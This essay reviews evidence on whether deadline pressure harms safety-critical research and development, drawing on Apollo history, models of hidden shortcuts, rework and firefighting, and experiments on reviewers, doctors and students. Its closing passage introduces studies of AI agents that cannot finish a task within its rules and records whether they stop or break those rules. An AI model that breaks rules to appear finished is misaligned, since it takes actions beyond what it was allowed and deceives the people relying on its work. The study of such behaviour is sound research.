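# Does Deadline Pressure Degrade Safety-Critical Research and Development?

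## What deadline pressure is and how its effect on quality can be measured

Deadline pressure is the strain on a project whose people have, or believe they have, less time than the work needs. Engineers, managers and accident investigators have long disagreed about its effect on rockets, medicines, aircraft and software, and people in the AI industry now disagree about it too. Some argue that people in a hurry skip checks, and that the faults they miss later cause accidents or need repairs that use up the time saved. Others argue that a firm date concentrates effort, discourages needless polishing and gets a useful product to people sooner. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all said within days of each other that AI development needed to slow down.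 Industry insiders were less hopeful, and told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

Both sides can cite the Apollo programme. NASA was trying to meet President Kennedy's goal of landing on the Moon before the end of the 1960s. On 27 January 1967, less than four weeks before the planned launch of Apollo 1, a fire in the sealed capsule killed three astronauts during a countdown rehearsal. The rocket carried no fuel, so NASA had treated the test as non-hazardous. According to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, the safety organisations therefore did not review it, and nobody had prepared for a rescue. The following Monday, flight director Gene Kranz told the flight controllers that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule" (quoted in Mandel, 2019, *Trial by Fire*).

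Nineteen months later, under the same deadline, NASA made a decision that looked more reckless. The lunar module was running late, and intelligence reports indicated that the Soviet Union was close to sending cosmonauts around the Moon. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without the module. That left four months to prepare, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. The Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, the second time with serious malfunctions. Apollo 8 left on 21 December 1968, orbited the Moon and brought its crew home.

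The Apollo 1 fire and the Moon landing both happened under the same deadline. Between them, NASA replaced a hatch that took at least 90 seconds to open with one that took three seconds, restricted combustible materials in the cabin, and set up a safety office independent of the spacecraft programme. Measuring the deadline's effect requires separating it from the effects of these changes.

### Time pressure, schedule compression and speed targets

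People are under time pressure when they have, or believe they have, less time than they need to do the work properly. The belief matters because two people with the same deadline may feel very different amounts of pressure. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, mentions that auditors who specialise in an industry report less time pressure than those who do not. Reports can also differ by rank. According to *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003), Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the investigation into the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, said that every manager denied there had been schedule pressure and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. A survey of only the managers would therefore have missed the pressure that the workers reported.

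Schedule compression is a property of the plan: someone sets a finish date earlier than the best estimate of when the work will be done. The software engineer Barry Boehm defined it as the percentage cut from a project's nominal duration. One common version of the measure is

compression = (estimated duration − agreed duration) ÷ estimated duration

If engineers estimate 20 months and the customer gets them to agree to 15, the compression is 25 per cent. This measure depends on the accuracy of the estimate, although it looks more objective than asking people how they feel. If the work needs 26 months but the team estimates 20 and agrees to 20, the measured compression is zero even though the team is six months short. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that errors in cost estimation are the usual cause of time pressure in software. In one workplace study they cite, some engineers admitted that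 estimating had turned into guessing what managers and customers wanted to hear.

A speed target is a goal for pace, such as a number of flights per year, a number of days per review, or early completion in return for a bonus. The US Federal Aviation Administration had 120 days to review an application for an experimental flight permit. *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020) reports that pressure to approve within that period interfered with the agency's evaluation of SpaceShipTwo, a commercial spacecraft that later broke up on a test flight. Pressure can also arise without a date or target, as in a race, where being first has rewards and each competitor's progress pushes the others to move faster.

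The end date also does not explain all the pressure that people feel from day to day. According to an early review of 88 incidents in the ground preparation of Space Shuttles, cited by Barth and colleagues, excessive pressure came less from the overall schedule than from poor scheduling and coordination. If this is right, a later launch date would have helped only a little.

Researchers measure pressure with questionnaires, project records or, occasionally, bodily signs such as skin conductance. In experiments they create pressure, usually with a time limit but sometimes with harder tasks or a reward for speed. These methods are not interchangeable, and treating them as equivalent may explain some of the conflict between studies.

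There are also decent theoretical reasons to expect mixed results. In psychology, the Yerkes–Dodson law holds that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. Research on scarcity suggests that people with too little time focus and waste less effort on inessentials, but also "tunnel", favouring whatever relieves the shortage now over what matters later. The same deadline may lead one programmer to drop an unnecessary feature and another to pick a quick fix. Other researchers classify pressure by kind instead of amount, separating challenges that people can meet from hindrances, such as a date they know to be impossible. Kuutila and colleagues note that the boundary between the two is not always clear.

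### Three ways of going faster

A project can go faster by leaving work out, doing work in parallel, or testing early and often. People who argue about "speed" often have different methods in mind.

Taking a shortcut means skipping or reducing a step, such as a test or a review, in a way that is not immediately visible. Software developers interviewed for one study in Kuutila and colleagues' review worked harder under pressure but also began to omit requirements, code reviews, unit tests (checks of small pieces of a program) and documentation. Skipping a code review is tempting in large part because it leaves no visible gap in the program.

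Parallel work keeps every step but changes the order or adds more steps. With concurrency, a project starts production or another later phase before the tests of an earlier phase are complete. If those tests reveal a fault, the builders have to alter what they have already made. In parallel development, several teams pursue different approaches to one goal, and the project drops those that do worse. The added cost is mostly money. Overlapping tasks can also endanger people directly. Before the first Shuttle flight, Kennedy Space Center had a practice of approving "side work" alongside hazardous operations, and Barth and colleagues list this among the causes of an accident in which technicians entered a compartment that was short of oxygen.

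Testing early and often shortens the cycle of build, test and correct. In iterative testing, engineers build early versions expecting some to fail, and use the failures to correct the design, as SpaceX does with its Starship rocket. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for the related practice of releasing AI systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear in use. A released AI system already has users who can be affected when it fails, whereas an empty rocket that fails over a cleared range puts few people at risk.

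These methods differ in their effects as well as in name. Eisenhardt and Tabrizi (1995), in *Accelerating Adaptive Processes*, compared 72 product development projects at computer firms. Repeated design iterations, extensive testing and frequent milestones were associated with faster development. Overlapping the steps, together with computer-aided design and early involvement of suppliers, was associated with speed only in mature parts of the industry. Neither planning nor rewarding people for keeping to the schedule sped up the work. The literature calls the package with overlapping steps a "compression strategy", but the term refers to a way of working, not an early finish date. *Managerial Decision Making in Project Acceleration* uses the same division to examine how the novelty of a project affects managers' choice between the two approaches. Both papers concern speed, and a method that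 gets computers to market sooner might still be unsuitable for building a reactor.

### Worse products, or just slower ones?

Asking whether haste hurts combines two questions. The first is whether pressure makes the product worse. The second is whether pressure shortens the whole project once we count rework, which is work people redo because the first attempt was faulty.

Deadline pressure can make the first version of a project worse and still shorten the project overall. Suppose a compressed schedule produces a first version two months early but with extra faults. If those faults take one month to repair, the project is still a month ahead. If they take five, it is three months behind, and the compression has failed even if speed was the only goal. Kuutila and colleagues found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under pressure, while most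 models for estimating software costs assume that compression raises the total hours. Both can be true, since people can work faster per hour and still need more hours in total. A project can also take more total hours and finish sooner if its manager adds staff.

The measured effect of deadline pressure depends largely on when the measurement ends. After the fire, NASA's first crewed Apollo flight slipped about 20 months, from February 1967 to October 1968, yet the landing still met its deadline in July 1969. A slower and more careful 1966 might have brought the landing forward, but there was only one Apollo programme, so there is nothing to compare it with. The delay may also fall on others. In The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), the columnist John Thornhill argued that a disaster could set off a public backlash and regulatory overreaction, though this is a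 forecast and not a finding. Such a reaction would delay a whole industry, and no company's project records would show it.

Both questions matter more in safety-critical work, where failures do serious damage, are hard to reverse, or harm outsiders who had no say in the decision to hurry. Developers can correct most programs after release, but a patient cannot undo taking a medicine, and a developer that has published an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it run) cannot recall every copy. Most research on deadlines, however, concerns ordinary software, where work is easy to redo. Its results may carry over to how people behave under pressure, but they carry over much less well to the consequences of a mistake.

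Quality has no single measure. Researchers mostly use four, and each can mislead:

- Escaped defects are faults that people find only after the product has been approved, released or flown. They are a better guide than faults found during testing, because a team that tests less also finds less, and its record improves as its product gets worse.
- Withdrawals are products, often medicines, that a maker or regulator takes off the market. They also depend on how hard anyone looks for harm and how readily a regulator acts.
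- Accident rates come closest to what people care about, but accidents are rare. Ten flights without a loss sound reassuring. Yet a rocket that fails on one flight in four would still get through ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time.
- Accuracy scores, such as the share of correct answers or of planted faults that a participant finds, come from experiments. They are precise, and some distance from a real product.

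Nick Reese, a former US Homeland Security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that people judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether they are on time and have not crashed. This standard is attractive because it covers both speed and safety, but it is harder to apply to a new technology, which has far fewer uses to measure than airlines have flights.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

If late, hurried projects are found to have more faults, the hurry may have caused the faults, or the faults may have caused the hurry, which is reverse causation. For example, testing of the lunar module in 1968 revealed numerous problems, which made it late and put the Moon landing under pressure. Kuutila and colleagues describe the same sequence in a product development project that had too few staff from the start. Its schedule slipped but the final date stayed the same, so the pressure rose. *Reviewing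 Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) proposes testing the hypothesis that overdue projects are lower in quality and need more rework. Even if that proved true everywhere, it would fit both explanations.

To isolate the effect of deadline pressure on quality, researchers need pressure that is unrelated to the state of the project. In a laboratory experiment, they can assign time limits at random. Elsewhere, they look for natural experiments, in which outside rules or events vary the pressure on sound and troubled projects alike.

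Selection is a separate problem, and it affects accident reports most. Barth and colleagues examined eight mishaps in human spaceflight and found inadequate schedule controls in five of them, mostly overambitious schedules. But the sample includes only mishaps. If five in eight uneventful missions also had overambitious schedules, then such schedules don't help predict which missions go wrong. Apollo 8 had a punishing schedule too, but a study of mishaps would leave it out because it succeeded. Kuutila and colleagues' review includes a survey in which the delivery date had affected the development process in 93 per cent of failed software projects, but this figure means little without the matching one for successful projects. A good investigation can usefully trace how a schedule led to a particular omission, but it can't establish how often schedules do so.

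Knowing how a decision turned out changes how people judge it, even when they have all the facts. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles that included everything the decision maker had known, and varied the outcome. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran a preregistered replication with 692 and also found the effect.

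Kranz's speech should be read with this in mind. It is frank testimony from someone who was there, but he gave it three days after three colleagues died, and he said in it that he did not know what the investigators would find. If the rehearsal had gone safely, people might have described the same habits as dedication. Apollo 8 presents the opposite problem, because it succeeded. NASA's history of the lunar missions, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, records that the agency's officials and contractor executives had no serious doubts about sending it to the Moon, though the rocket's record gave managers reason to hesitate. If the third Saturn V had failed, the accident report would probably have treated that lack of doubt as a major failing.

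A fairer test is to ask what the managers knew in August 1968 and which checks they kept. One important check, according to NASA, was that they would make no formal decision on a lunar flight until Apollo 7 had shown in Earth orbit that the spacecraft worked.

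## Models of a project that is pushed to finish sooner

A modeller can run a simulated project many times and change only the deadline, which is impossible with a real project such as NASA's Moon programme in 1966. Reverse causation and selection therefore do not arise. However, the modeller also decides how the simulated engineers behave. A model can show that a proposed mechanism is coherent and where its effect reverses, for example where extra time stops helping. Estimating the size of the effect in a real organisation requires measuring the model's inputs, and some of these, such as how much an engineer fears looking slow, are very hard to measure.

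### Shortcuts that a manager cannot see

Robert Austin of Harvard Business School described a team that fell behind while installing software in a new factory. According to *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from the operations research society INFORMS, the developers met their deadline by taking a shortcut. They knew it would eventually crash the system, but by then their role would be less obvious. The system crashed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

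*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models this kind of choice as a game between two developers who work for the same manager and compete for promotion. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021), which tested the model on students, gives the full rules. Each developer receives a task with a deadline. With probability p, some complication makes the deadline impossible to meet with good work. The developer can then report a delay and do the job properly, or take a shortcut and appear to be on time. The manager cannot tell a shortcut from good work, and neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is achievable.

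Three costs determine the choice:

- C is the damage to a developer's career from being late while the colleague appears to be on time. If both are late, neither looks bad and neither pays it.
- Q1 is the cost to each developer when one of them has taken a shortcut, since bad software harms the reputation of everyone at the firm.
- Q2 is the cost to each when both have taken shortcuts.

Austin assumes that C > Q2 > Q1 > 0, meaning that the developers care about quality but care more about their careers.

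Consider a developer who has an impossible deadline and expects her colleague to be honest. If she reports the delay, she looks bad only if the colleague happens to have an achievable deadline, which has probability 1 − p. Her expected cost is (1 − p) × C. A shortcut costs her Q1. Honesty is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p) × C ≤ Q1, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − Q1/C

Basten and colleagues used C = 4 and Q1 = 2, which puts the threshold for reporting a delay at half of deadlines being impossible. If 20 per cent are impossible, a team member's expected loss is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from reporting a delay and 2 from taking a shortcut, so she takes the shortcut. If 80 per cent are impossible, her expected loss from reporting is only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, because her colleague is probably late too, so she reports the delay.

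Adding slack can therefore lead to more shortcuts. Below the threshold, developers take a shortcut every time they face an impossible deadline, so the share of tasks with shortcuts equals p. At the threshold, it drops to zero. Reducing impossible deadlines from 40 to 20 per cent halves the number of shortcuts, but reducing them from 60 to 40 per cent raises the share of tasks with shortcuts from zero to 40 per cent, because a late developer now stands out. Even more generous deadlines would eventually remove most of the shortcuts, though Basten and colleagues note that developers may use the spare time to work more slowly or to add features nobody asked for.

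According to INFORMS, Austin advises managers to add time to the best estimate when planning, and to subtract time from it when setting targets for developers. Developers would then regularly miss their targets without disgrace.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that lateness hurts a developer only by comparison with colleagues. If the manager punishes every missed date, the career penalty stays at C however many colleagues are late, and the threshold disappears. The penalty for delay also does not fade in a race between firms, where a rival gains from any delay. The result also assumes that a developer who reports a delay gets more time, but if the date cannot move, the developer has no honest option.

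Even above the threshold, the developer may take shortcuts. If she expects her colleague to take them, she will look bad whenever she reports a delay, so it is safer to take them herself. The game is stable when both developers are honest and when both take shortcuts, and Austin assumes that they settle on honesty because it is better for both. Derek Jones, who blogs about software engineering, calls the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. With the costs that Basten and colleagues chose, that is true only below the threshold. Above it the game is a "stag hunt", in which a player does better by cooperating only if the other cooperates too. If everyone at a firm already takes shortcuts, they could keep taking them after the firm tightens its deadlines.

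Jones concludes that the analysis has no practical use because nobody has reasonable estimates of its variables, which is a good reason not to set deadlines by the formula. The model is still useful as a warning that punishing the one person who admits to being late encourages others to hide their problems. It also suggests making lone shortcuts easier to detect, which doesn't require changing the deadline. Jones mentions code reviews as one way to do this, and an independent safety office might do the same for a spacecraft.

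### The rework cycle

The developers in Austin's model take deliberate shortcuts but make no honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are central to the "rework cycle", a model from system dynamics, which is a method of simulating how quantities build up and affect one another. *The Rework Cycle* (Cooper, 1993) describes a version that Cooper and other consultants used on dozens of large projects. All tasks start in a pool of work to be done. Staff complete some correctly, and these need no further work. The others contain faults that nobody has noticed, so the project counts them as finished too. Months or years later, a test or a colleague who depends on the work reveals the fault, and the task joins a pool of known rework. Some of the repairs are also faulty and go through the cycle again.

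A small example shows how this affects the schedule. A job has 100 tasks. A careful team completes 10 tasks a week and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, while a rushed team completes 13 a week and gets 30 per cent wrong. Repairs are as likely to be faulty as original work. To get all 100 tasks right, the careful team must therefore do about 111 tasks (100 ÷ 0.9), including 11 repairs, and the rushed team about 143 (100 ÷ 0.7), including 43 repairs.

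| | Careful team | Rushed team |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per week | 10 | 13 |
| Share faulty | 10% | 30% |
| Weeks needed if a repair costs as much as the original task | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| Weeks needed if a repair costs twice as much | 12.2 | 14.3 |

These numbers are made up for illustration. Working 30 per cent faster saves almost no time when repairs take little work, and loses two weeks when they take a lot. The two teams finish at the same time when a repair takes about 6 per cent more work than the original task. If their fault rates differed less, rushing would still save time with repairs that took much more work.

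The table also assumes that tests find every fault. Suppose instead that they miss one faulty task in ten, and that a repair again takes as long as the original task. The rushed team takes 10.5 weeks and the careful team 11.0, so rushing looks better than it did in the table, because faults that nobody finds take no time to repair. But the rushed team delivers about four faulty tasks in every 100, compared with about one for the careful team.

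Cooper's measurements suggest that projects can need far more rework than in this example. The share of work that never needed redoing ranged from less than 10 per cent to 90 per cent. Commercial software did best, while advanced military aerospace projects typically went through at least four full rounds of rework in design. The sample probably makes projects look worse than they are, as Cooper acknowledges, because companies seldom call in consultants when work is going smoothly. A high rate of rework also does not show that haste caused it. Cooper finds more rework where the technological leap is larger, which would be true even without a deadline.

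The delay before anyone discovers a fault also matters, because other people build on the faulty work in the meantime. This is one reason why a repair can cost more than the original task. Undiscovered faults also make a project look closer to completion than it is. One of Cooper's clients had 1,000 people on a project that seemed about 70 per cent complete, and still seemed so a year later. Cooper estimated that real progress had risen from about 30 per cent to 60 per cent over that year. Another client began testing much earlier. Its testing costs rose, but total time and cost fell significantly, at least according to the consultant who had advised it.

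In the worked example, each team's pace and fault rate stay the same throughout. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built a more detailed simulation of software projects in which both can change. Pressure rises when the days of work remaining exceed the days available, and it affects the error rate, staff productivity and managers' decisions. Falling behind can therefore lead to further pressure. Their experiments suggested that schedule pressure considerably affects a project's duration and total effort.

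Managers' usual responses to a delay can make it worse. *The $2,000 hour* (Cooper, 1994) argues that overtime, demands for more output and rapid hiring may appear to help while they lower the quality of work and add to rework. Tired people get less done in each extra hour, and new employees need training from the people who are already behind.

Intermediate deadlines can help a team if they are not too close together. Kim van Oorschot's *Deadlines help Project Teams face Pressure* describes simulations, based partly on data from a real software project, that varied the number of intermediate deadlines. With a single deadline at the end, the team started slowly and then faced a long peak of pressure, with too little time to find and fix its errors. With monthly deadlines, the team never recovered between peaks. It became exhausted, paid less attention to errors and took more shortcuts. Intervals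 of two to three months worked best, though they may not suit other projects. It is plausible that intermediate deadlines help by preventing procrastination, but do harm when they come too fast for people to recover. This also qualifies Austin's argument for aggressive targets, because Austin's model assumes that developers never get tired.

### How firefighting spreads

Most firms share engineers across several projects, so rescuing one project can damage the next. *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) models this process. "Firefighting" here means the unplanned use of engineers to fix problems found late in a project.

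In the model, a firm launches one product a year, and each takes two years to develop. Engineers spend the first year preparing, for example by finding out what customers need, and the second designing and testing. Skipping preparation causes no visible trouble at first, but it increases the share of design tasks that go wrong a year later. When engineers are scarce, they are assigned to the product closest to launch. As a project manager at one company put it, "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch".

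Suppose the design year has 100 tasks and, as in the worked example, 10 per cent of tasks go wrong after full preparation and 30 per cent after none, with the rate changing linearly in between. Including repairs, design then takes the equivalent of 111 tasks after full preparation and 143 after none. Preparing the following year's product takes the equivalent of another 20 tasks. A firm that always prepares therefore needs capacity for 131 tasks a year, compared with 143 for a firm that never does.

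With a capacity of 135, a firm that completes 60 per cent of its preparation this year will have time for 65 per cent next year, then 73, 84, 99 and finally 100 per cent. If it completes only 40 per cent this year, the figure falls to 34 per cent next year, then 24, 6 and zero. The two cases have the same staff and workload, and differ only in whether the firm starts above or below its tipping point of 50 per cent.

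Repenning derives the general conditions under which firefighting spreads. In this example, the firm recovers from any bad year if its capacity is above 143 and sinks into firefighting even without a shock if its capacity is below 131. Between those values, the tipping point moves closer to full preparation as capacity falls, so a smaller disturbance is enough to push the firm past it. Firefighting does not spread if preparation takes more work than it saves, but Repenning considers that unlikely, given the evidence for the value of early work.

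In Repenning's simulation, the firm recovered from a 20 per cent increase in workload that lasted one year. It never recovered from a 25 per cent increase, even though the workload returned to normal the next year. The simulation illustrates how a single rushed year can do lasting harm, but the threshold between 20 and 25 per cent depends on the chosen parameters and doesn't indicate where a real firm would stop recovering.

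The model is simple, but its basis in fieldwork makes it more credible. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) draws on more than five years of research in American manufacturing firms, including over fifteen months at one site. It describes "Project X" at a maker of recreational products. The project started late, and its team rushed the preparation. Prototypes then revealed serious design flaws. Developers worked almost without a break for months, carrying parts to the test stations by hand. The product launched on time with only minor problems, and the company considered the project a success.

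But the engineers who saved Project X had come from other projects, whose schedules stayed the same. Those projects went into design with poorly specified concepts and needed rescuing in turn. A researcher who looked only at Project X's records would conclude that the tight deadline had worked.

Managers have trouble learning from this because the rescue succeeds within weeks, while the damage appears a year or more later in a different product. By then, managers can see engineers neglecting preparation, and may decide that the engineers are lazy or undisciplined. If managers respond by requiring more reports and supervising more closely, they leave the engineers even less time.

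Repenning and colleagues argue that postponing the troubled project does not help either, because the project still uses engineers and adds to the next year's workload. They recommend cancelling weak projects before design begins, keeping some engineers unassigned, and revising the plans of all the other projects when one gets into trouble. Firms rarely do this, in part because nobody likes to have a project cancelled.

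This advice to keep slack is compatible with Austin's model because it concerns a different kind of slack. In Austin's model, slack is extra days in a developer's deadline, and a developer who admits to being late gets more time. Repenning's model is of a firm with a fixed launch date, where slack means spare engineers and quality suffers when a team is overloaded. A firm could set ambitious targets and also keep engineers in reserve. It is in danger when it treats the ambitious targets as its plan and assigns all its engineers accordingly.

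Taylor and Ford (2006) extended the analysis to single projects and found that they can also have tipping points, beyond which rework grows faster than the team can clear it.

### Overload within minutes

Firefighting develops over years, but a crew or a control room can become overloaded within minutes. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) examine how a series of ordinary interruptions can overwhelm trained people. They start from cases such as the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. One of the crews had to cope with a diversion, low cloud, a narrow runway, unclear radio messages and a legal limit on its working hours, none of which was especially unusual.

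In the model, interruptions join a queue and stay there until someone deals with them correctly. Stress is the pace needed to clear the queue in the time available, compared with the normal pace:

stress = (interruptions waiting ÷ time allowed) ÷ normal rate of resolving them

Halving the time allowed doubles the stress, even if nothing else goes wrong. Performance follows the curve of the Yerkes–Dodson law.

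Before the curve peaks, a longer queue makes people work faster, which shortens the queue again. Past the peak, a longer queue makes them work more slowly. The tipping point lies on this falling side of the curve, at the level of stress where people resolve interruptions exactly as fast as new ones arrive. Beyond it, the queue grows, stress rises and performance falls further. In one simulation, the arrival rate doubled for a minute and the organisation recovered. When the rate rose by 120 per cent for a minute, performance collapsed even though arrivals had gone back to normal.

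The average workload is therefore a poor guide to safety. In another pair of simulations with the same average, the organisation with twice the variation in arrivals collapsed after about an hour. People can also misjudge how close they are to the tipping point, because they respond to pressure at first by working faster, and each success makes it seem that they can manage a little more.

This may not apply well to research and development. Psychologists dispute how widely the Yerkes–Dodson curve holds. Rudolph and Repenning defend its use for problems that people must resolve within minutes or hours, and point out that studies that do not find the curve often concern stress lasting weeks or months. Their model therefore fits a launch countdown better than a two-year design project. It also leaves out unfamiliar problems, for which people have no ready response and need to stop and think.

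Stopping to think during an overload is risky because the queue keeps growing. Rudolph and Repenning therefore see value in rules that people set beforehand and obey without argument. Climbers on Everest often agree on a time when everyone must turn back, however close they are to the summit. They can debate the rule at base camp, while they still have the time and oxygen to think clearly.

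## Controlled experiments on people and AI agents working against the clock

The models of Austin, Repenning and others depend on assumptions about how people behave when time runs short, for example that developers fear looking slow, or that work suffers once stress passes a certain level. Experiments can test such assumptions, and assigning time limits at random rules out reverse causation. But participants usually work for an hour or two on something nobody will use.

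### Reviewing and testing software in less time

In 2014, Mäntylä and colleagues published an experiment on reviewing requirements and designing tests, two tasks that hurried software projects often neglect. It used a crossover design, in which the same people work both with and without time pressure. The 54 participants produced 97 observations.

Under pressure, participants got more done per hour. The gain was d = 1.279 for test design and d = 0.650 for reviewing requirements. Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages against the spread of individual results:

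d = (average under pressure − average without pressure) ÷ standard deviation

If the results follow a bell curve, a d of 1.279 means the average person under pressure was more efficient than about 90 per cent of people without it. For a d of 0.650, the figure is about 74 per cent.

Mäntylä and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of effectiveness, meaning the quality of the result regardless of time taken. They also found no significant harm to motivation or increase in frustration. They concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods could make people more efficient at well-structured, straightforward tasks.

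The experiment found no loss of effectiveness, but this offers only limited reassurance because the experiment was small. Two tasks and two conditions leave about 24 observations in each group. With so few, a standard test would miss a real loss of half a standard deviation about six times in ten. A loss of that size would matter, because the average hurried reviewer would do worse than about 69 per cent of unhurried ones.

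In this sample, hurried reviewers found fewer faults. Kuutila and colleagues, whose review of the field shares an author with the experiment, give a p-value of 0.342 for the difference. If pressure had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. The result is compatible with no harm or with quite a lot of harm. The p-value for test quality was 0.922, and the two groups hardly differed on that measure.

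The efficiency gain also needs careful interpretation, because efficiency here means effectiveness divided by time. Suppose a tester finds ten faults in two hours, or eight in one hour. The shorter session is 60 per cent more efficient but misses two more faults. The owner of a shopping website might accept that, but a pacemaker manufacturer would want to find the other two. In Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment on manual testing, testers under time pressure were less effective but more efficient (p < 0.001 for both). A firm could use the saved hour for a second tester and find more faults overall, provided that the two testers miss different faults and the firm does spend the hour on testing.

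Other experiments in Kuutila and colleagues' review had mixed results. Topi and colleagues found that time pressure did not make people write database queries faster, and it reduced their efficiency. In an experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues, pressure cut the time for maintenance tasks by 20 per cent when the programs had no documentation, and had no effect when they did. In Fehrenbacher and Smith's study of people choosing software to buy, the participants who searched for information best were under time pressure and also had to write down the reasons for their choice. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that a small procedural requirement can keep hurried people careful.

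### The speed-accuracy trade-off in expert judgement

Psychologists call the general pattern the speed-accuracy trade-off. Someone who decides sooner has usually gathered less evidence and is more likely to be wrong. The first minutes of checking usually help more than later ones, so losing ten minutes may barely affect the work when the deadline is generous but can ruin it when the deadline is tight.

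Medical questions are a good test because researchers can score the answers as right or wrong. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants first answered clinical questions with no time limit and no help. They got 34 per cent right, about what they would get by guessing among three answers. They then answered using a search system for medical literature, under high, medium or low time pressure.

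Participants got 64.7 per cent right under low pressure, 54.9 per cent under medium pressure and 41.0 per cent under high pressure. The three groups had not differed significantly when they worked unaided. All the participants could search, but searching improved the score by 29 percentage points under low pressure and by only 10 under high pressure, so the tightest time limit removed nearly two-thirds of the benefit. Similarly, a project that keeps all its scheduled reviews but allows too little time for each may lose much of their value.

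The evidence on diagnosis is less consistent. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment on 42 physicians in which the researchers made one group feel that it was falling behind. That group answered faster and diagnosed less accurately. Two other studies in the same review did not find this. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, an online experiment with emergency physicians in the Philadelphia area, also found no significant effect of time pressure. The way the researchers framed the case did affect how likely the physicians were to identify the diagnosis of interest.

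Experienced doctors may recognise many cases almost at once and so lose little when their time is cut. Or a time limit in an online questionnaire may put little pressure on people who treat emergencies for a living. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

Researchers can also create pressure through an estimate, without setting a deadline. *Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2001) reports an experiment in which misleadingly low estimates were followed by more defects. A later review by Jørgensen, *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*, lists low quality as the danger of estimates that are too low, and work expanding to fill the estimate as the danger of estimates that are too high.

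The review also warns that estimators are easily misled and recover poorly, especially when they know about a constraint such as the budget. A customer who mentions a hoped-for date may therefore shift the engineers' estimate towards it, which hides some of the schedule compression.

### Shortcuts when honesty costs money

Basten and colleagues studied deliberate shortcuts, rather than the honest mistakes that reviewers and doctors make when they run out of time. Their two experiments tested Austin's prediction that people stop taking shortcuts once impossible deadlines are common enough. The participants were students near the end of a software development course at a German university. They worked in pairs and earned eight points a round, minus Austin's penalties for looking late and for poor quality. The researchers later converted the points into euros.

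In the first experiment, 48 students made decisions about work without doing it. In each round, a student facing an impossible deadline chose whether to deliver good work late or poor work on time. The student then learned which their partner had delivered, but not whether the partner's deadline had been realistic. In the second experiment, 124 students had to complete small web-programming tasks, some with impossible deadlines. Given the penalties used, shortcuts should have disappeared once half of all deadlines were impossible.

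| Experiment | Impossible deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of impossible deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming tasks | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Shortcuts did not disappear at the predicted threshold in either experiment. In the first, students took a shortcut on 75 per cent of impossible deadlines just below the threshold and on 42 per cent just above it. They became almost entirely honest only when 90 per cent of deadlines were impossible, and only after they had played 24 rounds and changed partners. In an earlier trial, different penalties put the threshold at two-thirds, and participants had not settled on honesty even when 90 per cent of deadlines were impossible.

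The results support part of Austin's argument, since students who faced an impossible deadline were more likely to admit to being late when such deadlines were common. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure can help quality under the conditions they studied. But a customer cares about the share of all tasks that involved shortcuts, which is in the last column of the table. In the programming experiment, that share was highest, at 36 per cent, when 90 per cent of deadlines were impossible. Students facing an impossible deadline were somewhat more honest in that condition, but there were far more of them.

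The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the main test treated over 1,500 choices in the first experiment as independent when they came from only 48 people who were reacting to one another. When Basten and colleagues compared pairs instead, the trend towards honesty was clear only in the second half of the first experiment and was not significant in the programming experiment.

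It is hard to say how students' choices would carry over to a real firm. A developer with a mortgage may fear lateness more than a student fears losing four points. An engineer whose valve could kill someone may also care more about quality. In Austin's terms, the penalties for lateness and for poor quality both rise, and the result depends on which rises more.

These sessions lasted about 90 minutes, too short for the exhaustion and firefighting that build up over months. More importantly, the experiments end when participants hand in their work, so nobody builds on the faulty parts or has to repair them. Laboratory evidence can show whether pressure made a particular piece of work worse, but not whether hurrying shortens a whole project once rework is included.

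### AI agents under pressure to finish

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, for example by searching files and running code. Experiments on agents avoid some of the difficulties of experiments on people, because researchers can test the same model on thousands of tasks, with and without pressure, and companies use the same models in real work.

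However, time pressure on a model differs from time pressure on a person, because a message that an hour remains does not reduce the model's computing time, and the model does not get tired. Most of these experiments therefore reveal little about the speed-accuracy trade-off. They are closer to Austin's game, because the agent cannot finish the task within the rules and the researchers record whether it stops or breaks them.

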